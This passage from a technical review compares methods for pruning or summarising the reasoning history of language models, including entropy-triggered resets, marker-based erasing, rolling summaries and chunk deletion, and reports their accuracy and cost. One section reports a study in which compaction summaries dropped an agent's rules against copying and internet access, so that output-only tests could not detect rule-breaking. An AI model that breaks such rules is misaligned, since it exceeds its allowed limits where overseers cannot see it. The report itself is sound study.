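One-sentence summaries can keep the useful part of a reply without the details that cause errors. In another conversation, the first reply contained a long program for splitting a table of texts into segments. The user later asked for a small test function that takes a single text. With the full history, the model reused the table program and never wrote the requested function. When the history was replaced with summaries, which mentioned the segmentation program but left out its code, the model wrote the function correctly. Across the four models, summaries also made the typical reply about 25% shorter.

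### Choosing when to remove replies

Since removal helps in some turns and does harm in others, Huang and colleagues trained a filter to decide for each turn. It estimates the probability $\hat P_i$ that the judge would prefer GPT-5.2's reply written with the full history. It then subtracts a penalty for length:

$$S_i = \hat P_i - \lambda\,\frac{l_i}{\bar l}$$

Here $l_i$ is the number of tokens in the earlier replies at turn $i$, $\bar l$ is the average over all turns, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight this length gets. The system keeps the replies if $S_i$ reaches a chosen threshold and replaces them with placeholders otherwise. The filter's inputs include the length of the history, whether the message is a new request, and numerical representations of the text.

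The filter kept more than 99% of the performance of the full history while using 87% of the tokens, so it reduced cost modestly and did not improve quality. Its predictions were weak, with an F1 of 0.61 out of 1. F1 here combines the share of the filter's positive predictions that were right with the share of true cases it found. No single input was a statistically reliable predictor. It seems hard to tell in advance which replies a model will need.

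An alternative is to train the model to ignore harmful replies that remain in the context. *MAIGO* (2026) attempts this by showing the model the full history during training and using the model's own predictions without the earlier replies as the reference.

### Starting again when the model becomes uncertain

Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues (2025), in *ERGO*, proposed removing replies only when the model's uncertainty jumps. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. For the token at position $i$, where the model gives token $v$ the probability $P_i(v)$, the entropy is:

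$$H_i = -\sum_v P_i(v)\log P_i(v)$$

If a model in the family puzzle gives Cara and Finn 50% each, the entropy at that token is 0.69. If it gives one of them 99% and the other 1%, the entropy is 0.06. ERGO averages the entropy over all the tokens in a reply and compares the result with the average for the previous reply. If it has risen by more than a set threshold, the system resets the conversation in three steps:

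1. The model rewrites all the user's messages so far as a single prompt.
2. A new copy of the model answers that prompt without seeing the old conversation.
3. The conversation continues from the new prompt and answer.

Khalid and colleagues report that ERGO raised average scores on five kinds of sharded task from 44 to 72 for GPT-4o-mini and from 51 to 76 for GPT-4o. These scores are close to the 74 and 79 that the models achieved when given all the shards in a single list.

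The resets can't account for all of that gain. GPT-4o reset about once every 51 shards, and a question had about six shards, so about one question in eight or nine involved a reset. Even if every reset had turned a complete failure into a success, the average would have risen by about 12 points, but the reported gain is 24. For GPT-4o-mini, the same calculation gives a maximum of about 21 points, but the reported gain is 27.

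Part of the explanation may be that Khalid and colleagues took the scores for ordinary conversations from Laban and Hayashi, who had used a different version of GPT-4o, rather than running those conversations themselves. Any other difference between the two set-ups would also appear as a benefit of ERGO.

A comparison of reset rules is more informative because the researchers ran all the versions themselves. With Llama 3.1 8B on tool calls, accuracy rose by 12.5 points when entropy triggered the resets, 8.5 when resets came every five shards, and 4.5 when they came at random. The entropy rule also used the fewest resets, so its timing seems to have helped. On database queries, the entropy rule gained 40 points and the fixed schedule gained 26, but the entropy rule used more than twice as many resets. Each test had only 50 questions.

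Rising entropy can show that a model is uncertain, but not that it is confidently wrong. ERGO might reset the conversation when the model gives Cara and Finn similar probabilities, but it might not when the model's own earlier reply has made it confident in Finn. Şenol's long conversations suggest that such confident errors are common. As GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61% to 8%, its repeated replies to the same question became slightly more alike in wording, and agreement between their final answers fell only from 0.79 to 0.64. Şenol didn't measure token entropy, so whether ERGO would have detected the drop in accuracy is untested.

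## Removing finished steps while a single problem is being solved

Reasoning history also builds up within a single problem. A reasoning model can write tens of thousands of tokens before it answers, and much of that text is finished work, such as abandoned attempts and calculations whose results the model has already used. Several methods delete this text while the model works and keep a simpler question, a result, a summary or the last few thousand tokens. Some of these methods raise accuracy. Others reach about the same accuracy with less memory or time, so their results don't show that the history was harmful.

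### When earlier steps stop mattering

In ordinary chain-of-thought, where each step depends on everything before it, the probability of a complete solution with question $Q_0$, steps $T_0, \ldots, T_N$ and answer $A$ is

$$p(A \mid T_0, \ldots, T_N, Q_0)\prod_{i=0}^{N} p(T_i \mid T_0, \ldots, T_{i-1}, Q_0)$$

In a Markov process, the next state depends only on the present one. Teng and colleagues use questions as states, where each new question $Q_{i+1}$ is simpler than $Q_i$ but has the same answer. The probability then becomes

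$$p(A \mid Q_N)\prod_{i=0}^{N-1} p(Q_{i+1} \mid Q_i)$$

In the family puzzle, such a state can consist of the question "Who is Ben's child?" and the facts about Ben and Cara. Once the model has reached this state, it no longer needs the steps it used to find Ben.

*The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues, 2025) points out that any chain of thought is technically a Markov process if the state includes everything written so far. This property is useful only when the state stays small.

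Yang, Srebro and colleagues (2025), in *PENCIL*, define what a smaller state has to preserve. Let $\pi(x)$ be the next token after the text $x$, and let $s(x)$ be the shortened version of $x$. Then for any texts $x$ and $x'$ and any continuation $y$:

$$\pi(s(x)) = \pi(x), \qquad s(x) = s(x') \;\Rightarrow\; s(xy) = s(x'y)$$

The first condition means that the next token is the same with the shortened text as with the full text. The second means that two histories with the same state remain interchangeable, whatever comes next. (A third condition is that shortening a state again leaves it unchanged.)

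A state that meets these conditions saves memory but can't raise accuracy, because the model continues exactly as it would have with the full text. Removing history can raise accuracy only if it changes what the model writes next.

Some theories of why written steps help also use the Markov property. Wang, Dong and Lei (2026), in *When does Chain-of-Thought Help*, treat each step as a random move between states. They prove that if every step follows the same rule, as when both hops in the family puzzle ask for a child, the number of worked examples a model needs falls roughly in proportion to the number of steps. There is no such guarantee if each step has its own rule. But they assume the Markov property, so their results can't show whether a real model does better without its earlier steps.

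### Atom of Thoughts

Atom of Thoughts, a method by Teng and colleagues, tries to make a model's reasoning follow the second formula. It uses only prompts, so the model is not specially trained to work without its history. To decide how to restate the question, the model labels which of its subquestions need the answer to an earlier one. These labels form a dependency graph, with an arrow from each subquestion to those that rely on it. The model then contracts the graph into one new question and repeats the same steps on it. The longest path in the first graph sets the maximum number of rounds, after which the model answers the question that remains.

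For the family puzzle, the subquestions would be "Who is Ana's child?" and "Who is that person's child?" Only the first is independent. Its answer, Ben, reduces the puzzle to "Who is Ben's child?" If the puzzle had asked for Ana's great-grandchild, the first contraction would produce "Who is Ben's grandchild?" and the second "Who is Cara's child?" The model might drop the sentence about Eli and Finn, but the method doesn't require it to.

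Teng and colleagues give the example of two different triangles that have $AB = 10$, the same side $AC$ longer than 10, and $\sin B = 3/5$. The task is to find the difference between their third sides. Solving the problem directly, the model used only $\cos B = 4/5$ and answered 6. With Atom of Thoughts, the first contracted question included $\cos B = \pm 4/5$, and the model reached the correct answer of 16. However, as printed, the second contracted question is identical to the first and lacks two equations that the final solution uses. Either this is a misprint or the last step still had access to earlier work.

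The researchers tested the method with GPT-4o-mini on six sets of problems. The table compares it with chain-of-thought and with the best of five other prompting methods on each set.

| Test set | Chain-of-thought | Best other method | Atom of Thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (multi-hop, F1) | 67.2 | 73.5 | 80.6 |
| LongBench (multi-hop, F1) | 57.6 | 61.0 | 68.5 |
| BBH (logic) | 78.3 | 83.4 | 86.0 |
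| MATH | 78.3 | 83.0 | 83.6 |
| GSM8K | 90.9 | 94.0 | 95.0 |
| MMLU-CF (general knowledge) | 69.6 | 71.1 | 70.9 |

The gains over chain-of-thought are largest on the multi-hop questions. On HotpotQA, GPT-4o-mini with this method beat the reasoning model o3-mini with ordinary chain-of-thought, which scored 77.2. The method raised o3-mini's score to 81.4, a gain of 4.2 points, compared with 13.4 for GPT-4o-mini.

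### Did dropping the history cause the gain?

Atom of Thoughts changes several things at once. It breaks up the question, makes several model calls and compares several answers before it stops. In the HotpotQA examples, the model also lists supporting sentences for its subquestions. The copying experiment by Du and colleagues suggests that picking out the evidence first can help by itself.

Extra computation alone doesn't seem to explain the HotpotQA result. Sampling five chains of thought and taking a vote raised accuracy on MATH by 3.5 points but lowered F1 on HotpotQA by one point. Organising the model calls better did help. AFlow, which searches for an effective sequence of calls, scored 73.5 on HotpotQA, an improvement almost half as large as that from Atom of Thoughts.

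The ablations cover only the two mathematics sets. Without the decomposition, accuracy fell from 83.6% to 82.9% on MATH and from 95.0% to 94.8% on GSM8K. When the researchers kept a single independent subquestion but removed the dependency graph, accuracy fell to 82.7% and 94.3%. Both reduced versions were still more than three points better than chain-of-thought, so most of the gain in mathematics came from something other than the graph. That could be the removal of history, the rewriting of the question, or the comparison of answers.

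Another result suggests that contraction alone does little for HotpotQA. Teng and colleagues contracted each question once and passed the contracted question to Forest of Thoughts, a method that explores several trees of possible reasoning steps. This scored 67.6 with two trees, while Forest of Thoughts without contraction scored 66.7 with eight. HotpotQA questions usually have two hops, so one contraction should have removed the first hop. If removing it were the main benefit, the score would probably be much closer to 80.6.

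On MATH, the same combination matched the eight-tree version (82.6% against 82.5%) with much less computation. This is a gain in cost, not accuracy.

Teng and colleagues also report that accuracy on MATH rose from 83.2% after one round to 92.7% after five. But the first figure covers 1,000 problems, and the second covers only the 207 that went on to a fifth round. The rise may reflect which problems continued, so it is poor evidence that extra rounds help.

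A direct test of whether removing the history helps would use the same subquestions and calls but leave the earlier reasoning in the context when the model solves the contracted question. None of the ablations does this. The prompt for writing the contracted question also includes the full earlier reasoning, so the procedure removes the history only after the model has used it to write that question. The HotpotQA result is good evidence that the whole procedure works, but it only weakly supports the claim that removing the history is the reason.

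The procedure also has no way to repair a bad decomposition, which Teng and colleagues say occurs often. In one of their examples, the question is whether Cypress and Ajuga are both genera. The contracted version takes it as known that Cypress is a genus and asks only about Ajuga. The correct answer to the original question is no, but the answer to the new one is yes. (Contraction didn't introduce this error, since the model had already made it in the first round.)

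### Erasing work once its result is known

PENCIL keeps the original problem and erases only the work that has already produced a result. The model writes three special markers as it reasons. One opens a piece of work, one separates the work from its result, and one closes it. With the symbols $\triangleright$, $\mid$ and $\triangleleft$ for these markers, the rule is

$$C \;\triangleright\; T \;\mid\; A \;\triangleleft \quad\Rightarrow\quad C\,A$$

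$C$ is the earlier context, $T$ is the work, and $A$ is its result. As soon as the model writes the closing marker, a program deletes $T$ and the markers. In the family puzzle, the model could start a piece of work, search through the mothers, check Dora by mistake, and record the result "Ana's child is Ben". The context would then contain only the original puzzle followed by that result.

A piece of work can contain other pieces, just as a function in a program can call other functions. A result can also start a new piece of work, which lets the model replace a problem with a simpler one, much as Atom of Thoughts does.

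Yang and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch to reason this way. A program solved each training problem, wrote out its steps with the markers and applied the rule. The models therefore learned to work from the shortened text without having to adapt from ordinary reasoning.

One task was Einstein's puzzle, in which clues such as "the green house is immediately to the right of the one with birds" determine who owns the fish. The researchers compared PENCIL with chain-of-thought in transformers of the same size (about 25 million parameters), using 100 new puzzles of each size.

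| Houses × attributes | Chain-of-thought | PENCIL |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 99% | 99% |
| 4 × 4 | 34% | 100% |
| 5 × 5 | 25% | 97% |

The large difference comes from the models' context window, which was limited to 2,048 tokens for both. The researchers cut off anything longer. Without erasing, the longest solution to a 5 × 5 puzzle took about 151,000 tokens. With erasing, the longest sequence was about 3,300. The chain-of-thought model could therefore see only a small part of a long solution, and its 25% accuracy is close to the 20% expected from guessing. The comparison shows how much more a model can do with the same window when finished steps are erased, but not that a complete history would have confused it.

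A fairer comparison used logical formulas with three to six variables and did not limit the context window. Both methods could in principle reach perfect accuracy, and PENCIL's clearest benefit was that it learned faster for the same amount of computation.

Yang and colleagues also proved that erasing can, in theory, keep memory use close to the minimum. If a computation takes $t$ steps and $m$ units of memory, a suitable transformer using PENCIL can carry it out in a context proportional to $m$, while generating a number of tokens proportional to $t$. Ordinary chain-of-thought needs a context that grows with $t$ because it never deletes anything.

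In the proof, the model reduces the text to its state only once the text is more than twice as long as that state. Doing this after every token would keep the context short, but rewriting the state each time would multiply the work by roughly $m$. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that a language model would learn them or could tell which parts of an argument in English are safe to erase.

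### Replacing each stretch of reasoning with a summary

Language models don't usually solve problems by following a known algorithm, so it is harder to mark exactly where a step ends. *InftyThink* (Yan, Shen et al., 2025) has the model summarise its progress instead. The model reasons for a limited number of tokens, usually up to 4,000, and then writes a summary. In the next round it receives only the question and the latest summary. This repeats until it writes a conclusion.

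To train models for this format, the researchers took 220,000 mathematics solutions with reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, divided the reasoning into segments and had Llama 3.3 70B summarise the progress up to the end of each segment. They then fine-tuned each model twice, once on the original solutions and once on the divided ones. The table shows accuracy with full history and with summaries.

| Model | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
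|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 75.2% → 79.6% | 26.5% → 35.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 89.5% → 91.3% | 43.9% → 53.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.1% → 82.3% | 41.4% → 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 93.9% → 93.1% | 57.4% → 59.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 96.2% → 95.8% | 63.5% → 68.2% |

The gains were mostly larger in the smaller models, and the two largest models' scores fell slightly on MATH-500. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a set of 30 competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 33% to 44%. It also improved when it was interrupted more often, with segments of up to 2,000 tokens (38%), or less often, with segments of up to 6,000 (39%).

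The gain in accuracy may have causes other than the removal of distracting reasoning. Many base models were trained on texts of only 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, and short segments keep them within that range. Summaries also let a model keep reasoning when it would otherwise have reached its length limit. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B wrote about 20,000 tokens per problem with summaries and 16,000 without. Despite the extra tokens, most of the models finished sooner on average, because they attended to less text for each new token.

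Training seems to matter. When the researchers used only prompts to make a 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill model stop, summarise and continue, its accuracy fell from 85.5% to 83.6% on MATH-500 and from 34.7% to 26.8% on GPQA-Diamond, though it rose by two points on AIME 2024. Having Llama 3.3 70B write the summaries reduced the losses but didn't remove them, so the model also had to learn how to continue from a summary.

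### Learning what to keep

Fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate summaries, but not which ones lead to right answers. Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *InftyThink+*, added reinforcement learning, which rewards every round of a solution if the final answer is correct. In one version, the reward also depends on the number of rounds $n$:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 - \left(\dfrac{n-1}{5}\right)^2 & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ 0 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

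The reward for a correct answer is 1 after one round, 0.84 after three and 0.36 after five. A wrong answer gets no reward, so the model can't gain by giving up early.

The next table compares three versions of two models, averaged over MATH-500, AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond. All of them had reinforcement learning.

| Model | Method | Accuracy | Tokens per problem | Time per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
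| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Full history | 47.3% | 14,450 | 149 s |
| | Summaries | 54.0% | 20,020 | 100 s |
| | Summaries, reward for fewer rounds | 50.6% | 10,660 | 48 s |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Full history | 57.1% | 13,630 | 535 s |
| | Summaries | 58.7% | 15,690 | 265 s |
| | Summaries, reward for fewer rounds | 56.7% | 10,320 | 155 s |

The results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model are some of the best evidence that working from summaries can raise accuracy. With the reward for fewer rounds, the model scored higher than the full-history version while writing about a quarter fewer tokens, so longer reasoning can't explain the gain. With the same reward, the 4-billion-parameter model was slightly less accurate than its full-history version but took less than a third of the time.

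Two further tests examined what the smaller model had learned. The first replaced its summaries with ones written by Qwen3-4B-Instruct. This raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 29.5% to 32.4% before reinforcement learning, but lowered it from 50.9% to 48.4% afterwards. The smaller model had apparently learned to write summaries that suited the way it continued its reasoning.

The second test made the trained model summarise at fixed or random points instead of choosing its own. This lowered its AIME 2024 score by 2.5 to 3 points, so it kept most of its gain. This suggests that choosing when to stop helps but is not essential.

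### Keeping only the end of the reasoning

Aghajohari and colleagues do without summaries. In their training method, Delethink, the model reasons in chunks of up to 8,000 tokens. At the end of each chunk, the program deletes everything except the question and the last 4,000 tokens, and the model continues from there. (It also keeps the first hundred tokens of the first chunk, which may contain a plan.) If $q$ is the question and $y_{l-1}$ is the text of the previous chunk, the next chunk starts from

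$$x_l = q \;\oplus\; \text{last } m \text{ tokens of } y_{l-1}$$

where $\oplus$ joins two pieces of text. With chunk size $c$, the most the model can write in $k$ chunks is $c + (k-1)(c-m)$ tokens. Five chunks with $c = 8{,}000$ and $m = 4{,}000$ allow 24,000.

Suppose the model writes "Ana's child is Ben" early in a chunk and doesn't repeat it. The reset deletes that line, but the question remains, so the model can work out the first hop again. Reinforcement learning rewards only correct final answers, so a model that restates useful results near the end of each chunk should do better, even though no one specifies what text it should carry forward.

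The researchers trained the 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill model this way and compared it with the same model trained on full histories of up to 24,000 tokens. They tuned the training settings for the full-history version and reused them for Delethink. Delethink scored higher on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and another mathematics competition from 2025. On graduate-level science questions and programming, it scored the same or slightly higher. This comparison is fairer than PENCIL's because the full-history model had room for everything it wrote.

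The result is evidence that the model didn't need most of its earlier reasoning, and perhaps that it performed better without it. Aghajohari and colleagues speculate that models may reason better in short contexts because most of their pretraining texts are short. They didn't test whether errors or irrelevant steps in the deleted text had hurt performance.

When both models could write more than 24,000 tokens, the full-history model stopped improving, while Delethink kept improving up to about 128,000. This may be partly because deletion hides how much the model has already written. When the researchers deleted the full-history model's old text as it worked, without retraining it, its accuracy rose by nearly four points, but the gain disappeared when the model could see up to 16,000 tokens. Their explanation is that a model that sees fewer than 8,000 tokens has no sign that it is near its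 usual limit, so it keeps writing. If so, the gain comes from longer reasoning, not from removing distracting text.

### What the short context saves

With full history, each new token attends to all the earlier ones, so the computation for attention grows with the square of the length. In Delethink, each chunk takes a fixed amount of computation, so the total grows in proportion to the number of chunks. The table gives a rough count of the token pairs attention compares, leaving out the question.

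| Reasoning length | Full history | Chunks of 8,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 24,000 tokens | 288 million pairs | 160 million pairs |
| 96,000 tokens | 4,608 million pairs | 736 million pairs |

However, Delethink processes most tokens twice, once when the model writes them and again when they begin the next chunk. Below about 30,000 tokens, this makes total computation, including attention, slightly higher than with full history. Training at 24,000 tokens was still faster with Delethink, taking 215 seconds per step instead of 249, because shorter contexts use less memory and let the hardware handle more problems at once.

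The savings are much larger for long reasoning. Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that training a model to write about 96,000 tokens per problem would take 7 months on one Nvidia H100 chip with Delethink and 27 months with full history. They trained a Delethink model with that limit, but training the full-history equivalent was beyond their budget, so they couldn't compare the two models' accuracy.

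### Models that never learned to forget

Delethink's deletion rule also mostly preserves accuracy in models that weren't trained to use it. The original R1-Distill-1.5B did about as well with 8,000-token chunks as with its full history. Two larger models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-30B, matched or came close to their usual accuracy with 16,000-token chunks but did worse with 8,000. On the 198 science questions of GPQA-Diamond, gpt-oss-120b solved 161 with deletion and 159 without, by majority vote, and Qwen3-30B solved 138 either way.

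This seems to conflict with the results of the prompt-only version of InftyThink, which usually lowered accuracy. One difference is that Delethink keeps the model's own recent words, so the model continues in the middle of its reasoning. Prompt-only InftyThink has it continue from a summary, which it hasn't been trained to do.

The amount of text a model needs to keep depends on the model and the task. With 8,000-token chunks, shortening the retained text from 7,000 tokens to 1,000 hardly changed the accuracy of the R1-Distill models. Qwen3-30B did better on competition mathematics and programming when it kept more text. With 2,000-token chunks, even the R1-Distill models rarely finished their answers. Deletion also did more harm on large crosswords, where the model has to remember the words it has already filled in.

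The evidence from trained models is narrower because the InftyThink and Delethink experiments covered only models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The gains in InftyThink tended to be smaller for larger models. None of the experiments includes a flagship model from 2026, so they don't show whether removing finished steps would make the strongest models more accurate.

### Other forms of memory and shorter traces

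Later methods differ mainly in the form of the state. *MEMENTO* (2026) teaches language models to manage their own context. *Register Tokens for Bounded-State Reasoning in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes MEMENTO as one of several methods that summarise earlier reasoning. The method in *Register Tokens* stores the state as vectors instead of words, and keeps these vectors when it clears each finished chunk of text. It is for diffusion language models, which fill in many tokens of a passage together.

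*Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) applies the idea to puzzles such as Sudoku and Sokoban. The model sees the current position instead of a list of its past moves, and a separately trained model works out the next position. This resembles Şenol's computed state, except that a learned model can get the position wrong. The paper suggests the same approach for programming, where a model could read the current code instead of a record of its edits.

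Other methods shorten the reasoning itself. In the first InftyThink paper, Yan and colleagues describe two of them. TokenSkip estimates how significant each token is and leaves out the redundant ones, which they say affects the model's reasoning performance. LightThinker compresses finished reasoning into internal vectors. Aghajohari and colleagues describe a method that uses a second model to find irrelevant tokens and repeated steps, and others that reward a model for reaching correct answers in fewer words.

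The main aim of this pruning is to keep accuracy about the same with less computation. Delethink deletes old text so that the model can go on reasoning, whereas a model that learns from pruned traces writes less. Learning to write less could remove useful checks along with the repetition. Von Recum and colleagues concluded that phrases such as "let me check" help models recover, although they add no facts and may look redundant.

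## When removing history lowers accuracy

Deleting finished work is safe only if what remains contains everything the later hops need. Suppose a system works out that Ana's child is Ben, then shortens the puzzle to "Ben is the father of Cara. Eli is the father of Finn. Who is Ana's grandchild?" Nothing in this text identifies Ben as the bridge entity, so the model has no starting point for the second hop and can only guess between Cara and Finn. Keeping the result "Ana's child is Ben" would prevent this. So would keeping the original sentence about Ana, because the model could then repeat the first hop.

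It is hard to guarantee that a summary meets this condition. *KVMem* (2026) points out that two different histories can produce the same summary. "Ana has one child, and the next step is to find that child's child" is accurate whether the child is Ben or Eli, and a model given only this sentence can't determine which. A careful summary of the puzzle would include the name because the next step is obvious, but in open-ended work nobody knows in advance which details will matter.

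Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, state the condition formally. Let $Z$ be what the system keeps, $W$ the reasoning it removes and $a$ the model's next action. If

$$\pi(a \mid Z, W) = \tilde\pi(a \mid Z)$$

holds at every step, where $\pi$ and $\tilde\pi$ are the model's probabilities before and after removal, then removal doesn't change how likely any outcome is. Like the similar condition for PENCIL, this rules out gains as well as losses.

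They also prove an upper bound for cases where the condition nearly holds. If removal changes each action with probability at most $\varepsilon$, it changes a run of $K$ steps with probability at most $1-(1-\varepsilon)^K$. When $\varepsilon$ is 2%, the bound is 18% for ten steps and 64% for fifty. A changed run may be better or worse than the original.

### A break-even calculation

The following numbers are invented, but they illustrate the trade-off. Suppose that each step succeeds with probability 0.95 when the model has its full history and 0.98 when it has a clean state, provided the state contains what the step needs. Suppose also that it does so with probability 0.99, and that the step fails otherwise. The chances of completing ten steps are then

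$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60 \qquad \text{and} \qquad (0.98 \times 0.99)^{10} \approx 0.74$$

Removing history raises accuracy as long as the last probability is above $0.95/0.98$, or about 0.97. At 0.95, the chance of completing all ten steps with the clean state drops to 49%. The break-even point is the same for any number of steps, but the difference in accuracy on either side of it is larger for longer tasks.

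The calculation assumes that steps succeed or fail independently, but real steps don't. It also assumes that the full history lowers accuracy no more at step ten than at step one. In the running-total experiments, accuracy fell as the history grew, which would favour removal. But a fact that the model first needs at step eight may have to remain in the state through seven rewrites. If each rewrite preserves it with probability 0.99, it lasts through all seven with probability 0.93, which is below the break-even point.

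### Reasoning kept between tool calls

The clearest measured drops in accuracy come from tool-using agents. These agents reason, call a tool such as a search engine, read the result and reason again. When the developer's program resends the transcript, it can include or omit the earlier reasoning.

MiniMax (2025), a company that develops open-weight models, compared the two options for its M2 model.

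| Test | Earlier reasoning dropped | Earlier reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| Tau² (customer service) | 64 | 87 |
| BrowseComp (difficult web searches) | 31.4 | 44.0 |
| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | 67.9 | 75.7 |
| xBench | 66.0 | 72.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 67.2 | 69.4 |

MiniMax published these scores to persuade developers to send the reasoning back, and it didn't report how much they vary between runs. A gain of 2 points could be noise, but a gain of 23 points is less likely to be.

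Some of the loss may come from training. According to *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), MiniMax trained M2 on transcripts in which reasoning alternates with tool calls and results, so a transcript without the reasoning differs from the model's training data. However, when MiniMax tested the later M2.7 on web searches, its system dropped all the model's replies and tool results once they filled 30% of the context window, so that the search could continue.

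OpenAI reports smaller gains. In *Why we built the Responses API*, Coffey and Mital (2025) write that GPT-5 scored 5% better on TAUBench, an earlier version of the customer-service test, purely because the newer interface preserved its reasoning. The Decoder, quoting OpenAI's prompting guide, reports a rise from 73.9% to 78.2%, which may come from the same comparison.

OpenAI's current guide, *Using GPT-6.2*, warns that answer quality can decline when the model loses its earlier reasoning, and that the model may spend tokens repeating work. Starting with GPT-6.2, the interface drops reasoning when a developer edits an earlier part of the conversation. Cutting an irrelevant passage from the history can therefore delete useful reasoning too, and comparing accuracy before and after the cut would not separate the effect of removing the passage from the effect of losing the reasoning.

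Other providers give different advice. Li, Jia and colleagues (2026) report in *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model* that Anthropic requires keeping the reasoning from the current round of tool calls, Google warns of worse results without earlier reasoning, and DeepSeek advises discarding it.

Their own experiment suggests that no single rule for removing history suits every model. They tested eight open models on up to 794 multi-turn tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. They deleted the reasoning from all earlier turns but kept the actions, the results and the current turn's reasoning. They ran each condition with three random seeds, and an automatic checker graded the outcomes without information about the condition.

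The effect ranged from a loss of 51.3 percentage points to a gain of 3.9. Model size didn't explain the difference, because the effects spanned 51.5 points among models with 32 billion parameters. Li and colleagues therefore recommend testing every new model both ways. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) found that keeping earlier reasoning improved Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B by roughly 3% to 5% on the same leaderboard's multi-turn tasks. *DeepTool* (2026) reports gains on all seven of its benchmarks.

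### Old reasoning or new reasoning?

An agent that loses its earlier reasoning can often reason again. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) separates the benefit of keeping earlier reasoning from the benefit of new reasoning, using a task where the agent has to track a changing state. Qwen3-8B's violation rate was 22.8% without reasoning and 1.4% to 2.3% with it. The rate stayed low even when the program removed each turn's reasoning before the next turn, so most of the benefit came from new reasoning. Earlier reasoning could partly substitute for new reasoning, and its estimated benefit was larger in longer episodes. However, most of the agents' visible replies also contained a short reasoning note, so some earlier reasoning may have remained after the removal.

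Keeping earlier reasoning can also lower performance. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) tested Qwen3.8-Flash in open-ended conversations. With its earlier reasoning in the context, the model did worse on average at reaching social goals, giving emotional support, and persuading people to donate. It improved only at bargaining, where its average margin rose from 0.51 to 0.57.

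Wang, Luo and colleagues propose that old reasoning matters while it contains a conclusion that is recorded nowhere else. To test this, they stopped an agent partway through an office task and resumed it from the same point with different parts of its reasoning removed.

| Reasoning the agent could still see | Score |
|---|---|
| All of it | 0.872 |
| Only the latest | 0.872 |
| All but the latest | 0.760 |
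| None | 0.675 |

In another test, the agent had already written the relevant code to disk. Clearing its reasoning left the score unchanged at 0.759, although the agent then wrote about two and a half times as much new reasoning. This fits the proposal, but the evidence is thin. In a parallel test with the same starting score of 0.872, deleting all the reasoning lowered the score only to 0.815.

The researchers also examined 265 points in ordinary runs. When a conclusion existed only in the reasoning, the agent later derived something again, reasoned further or changed its plan 67% of the time, compared with 36% when the conclusion was also somewhere else, such as a file or tool result. Comparing points within the same task narrowed the gap to 20 percentage points (confidence interval 1 to 37).

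Deleting all earlier reasoning raised the average score on a set of 80 tasks from 0.627 to 0.718. The baseline may have been unusually low, since deleting a random 5% of the reasoning tokens also raised the score, to 0.680. On the full set of 260 tasks, Wang and colleagues deleted the most predictable 80% of the blocks in each reasoning trace. The average score rose from 0.699 to 0.718, but only because security tasks gained 23 points. Scores on coding, office and web tasks each fell by 2 to 6 points.

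### What summaries leave out

Most agent systems rely on compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied how compaction affects performance on long tasks. In one task, the agent had to rebuild a program from its documentation and a working copy it could run but not read. The instructions included three rules against cheating: the agent could not copy the original, access the internet, or derive its implementation from the original.

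On average, the first summary left out about one of the three rules, and after ten compactions about two were missing. In logs of real coding sessions, summaries were about six times as likely to lose instructions about how to work and what to avoid as they were to lose descriptions of what to build.

The agents' scores barely reflected this. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about as well when compaction began at 160,000 tokens as when it began at 380,000. Salle and colleagues explain that these agents can reread their files to recover the goal and their progress, but the rules appear only in the opening message. A test that checks only whether the program works can't detect that an agent forgot a rule against copying.

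GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a smaller context window, scored 0.38 on replicating research papers when compaction began at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 when it began at 260,000 or later. Removing the reasoning before writing the summary lowered GPT-5.4's score on the same test from 0.59 to 0.43 but didn't lower the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.3-Codex. These comparisons are quite rough because the test used three papers, with two runs of each.

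Summaries also often omit exact values. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) gives the example of a summary that records that the drug erlotinib inhibits several related enzymes, but not how strongly it inhibits each one. That summary is adequate unless a later step depends on knowing which enzyme the drug inhibits most.

One remedy is to store the full history where the agent can look things up. According to the survey *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026), methods that can retrieve discarded material beat those that can't when both have the same memory budget. But when Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file, no model did better than with an ordinary summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. Perhaps an agent doesn't search for a detail unless something in the summary suggests the detail is missing.

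### Irrelevant tokens that help

Text with no useful content can also raise accuracy. The study that gave Claude Opus 4.5 lookup tables for each hop also tested questions about facts that models had to recall from training. One question was which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. The model had to answer without writing any reasoning first. In one version, the prompt included filler tokens after the question, counting from 1 to 300.

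| Model | Two hops, without → with filler | Three hops, without → with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% → 60% | 18% → 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% → 31% | 5% → 7% |

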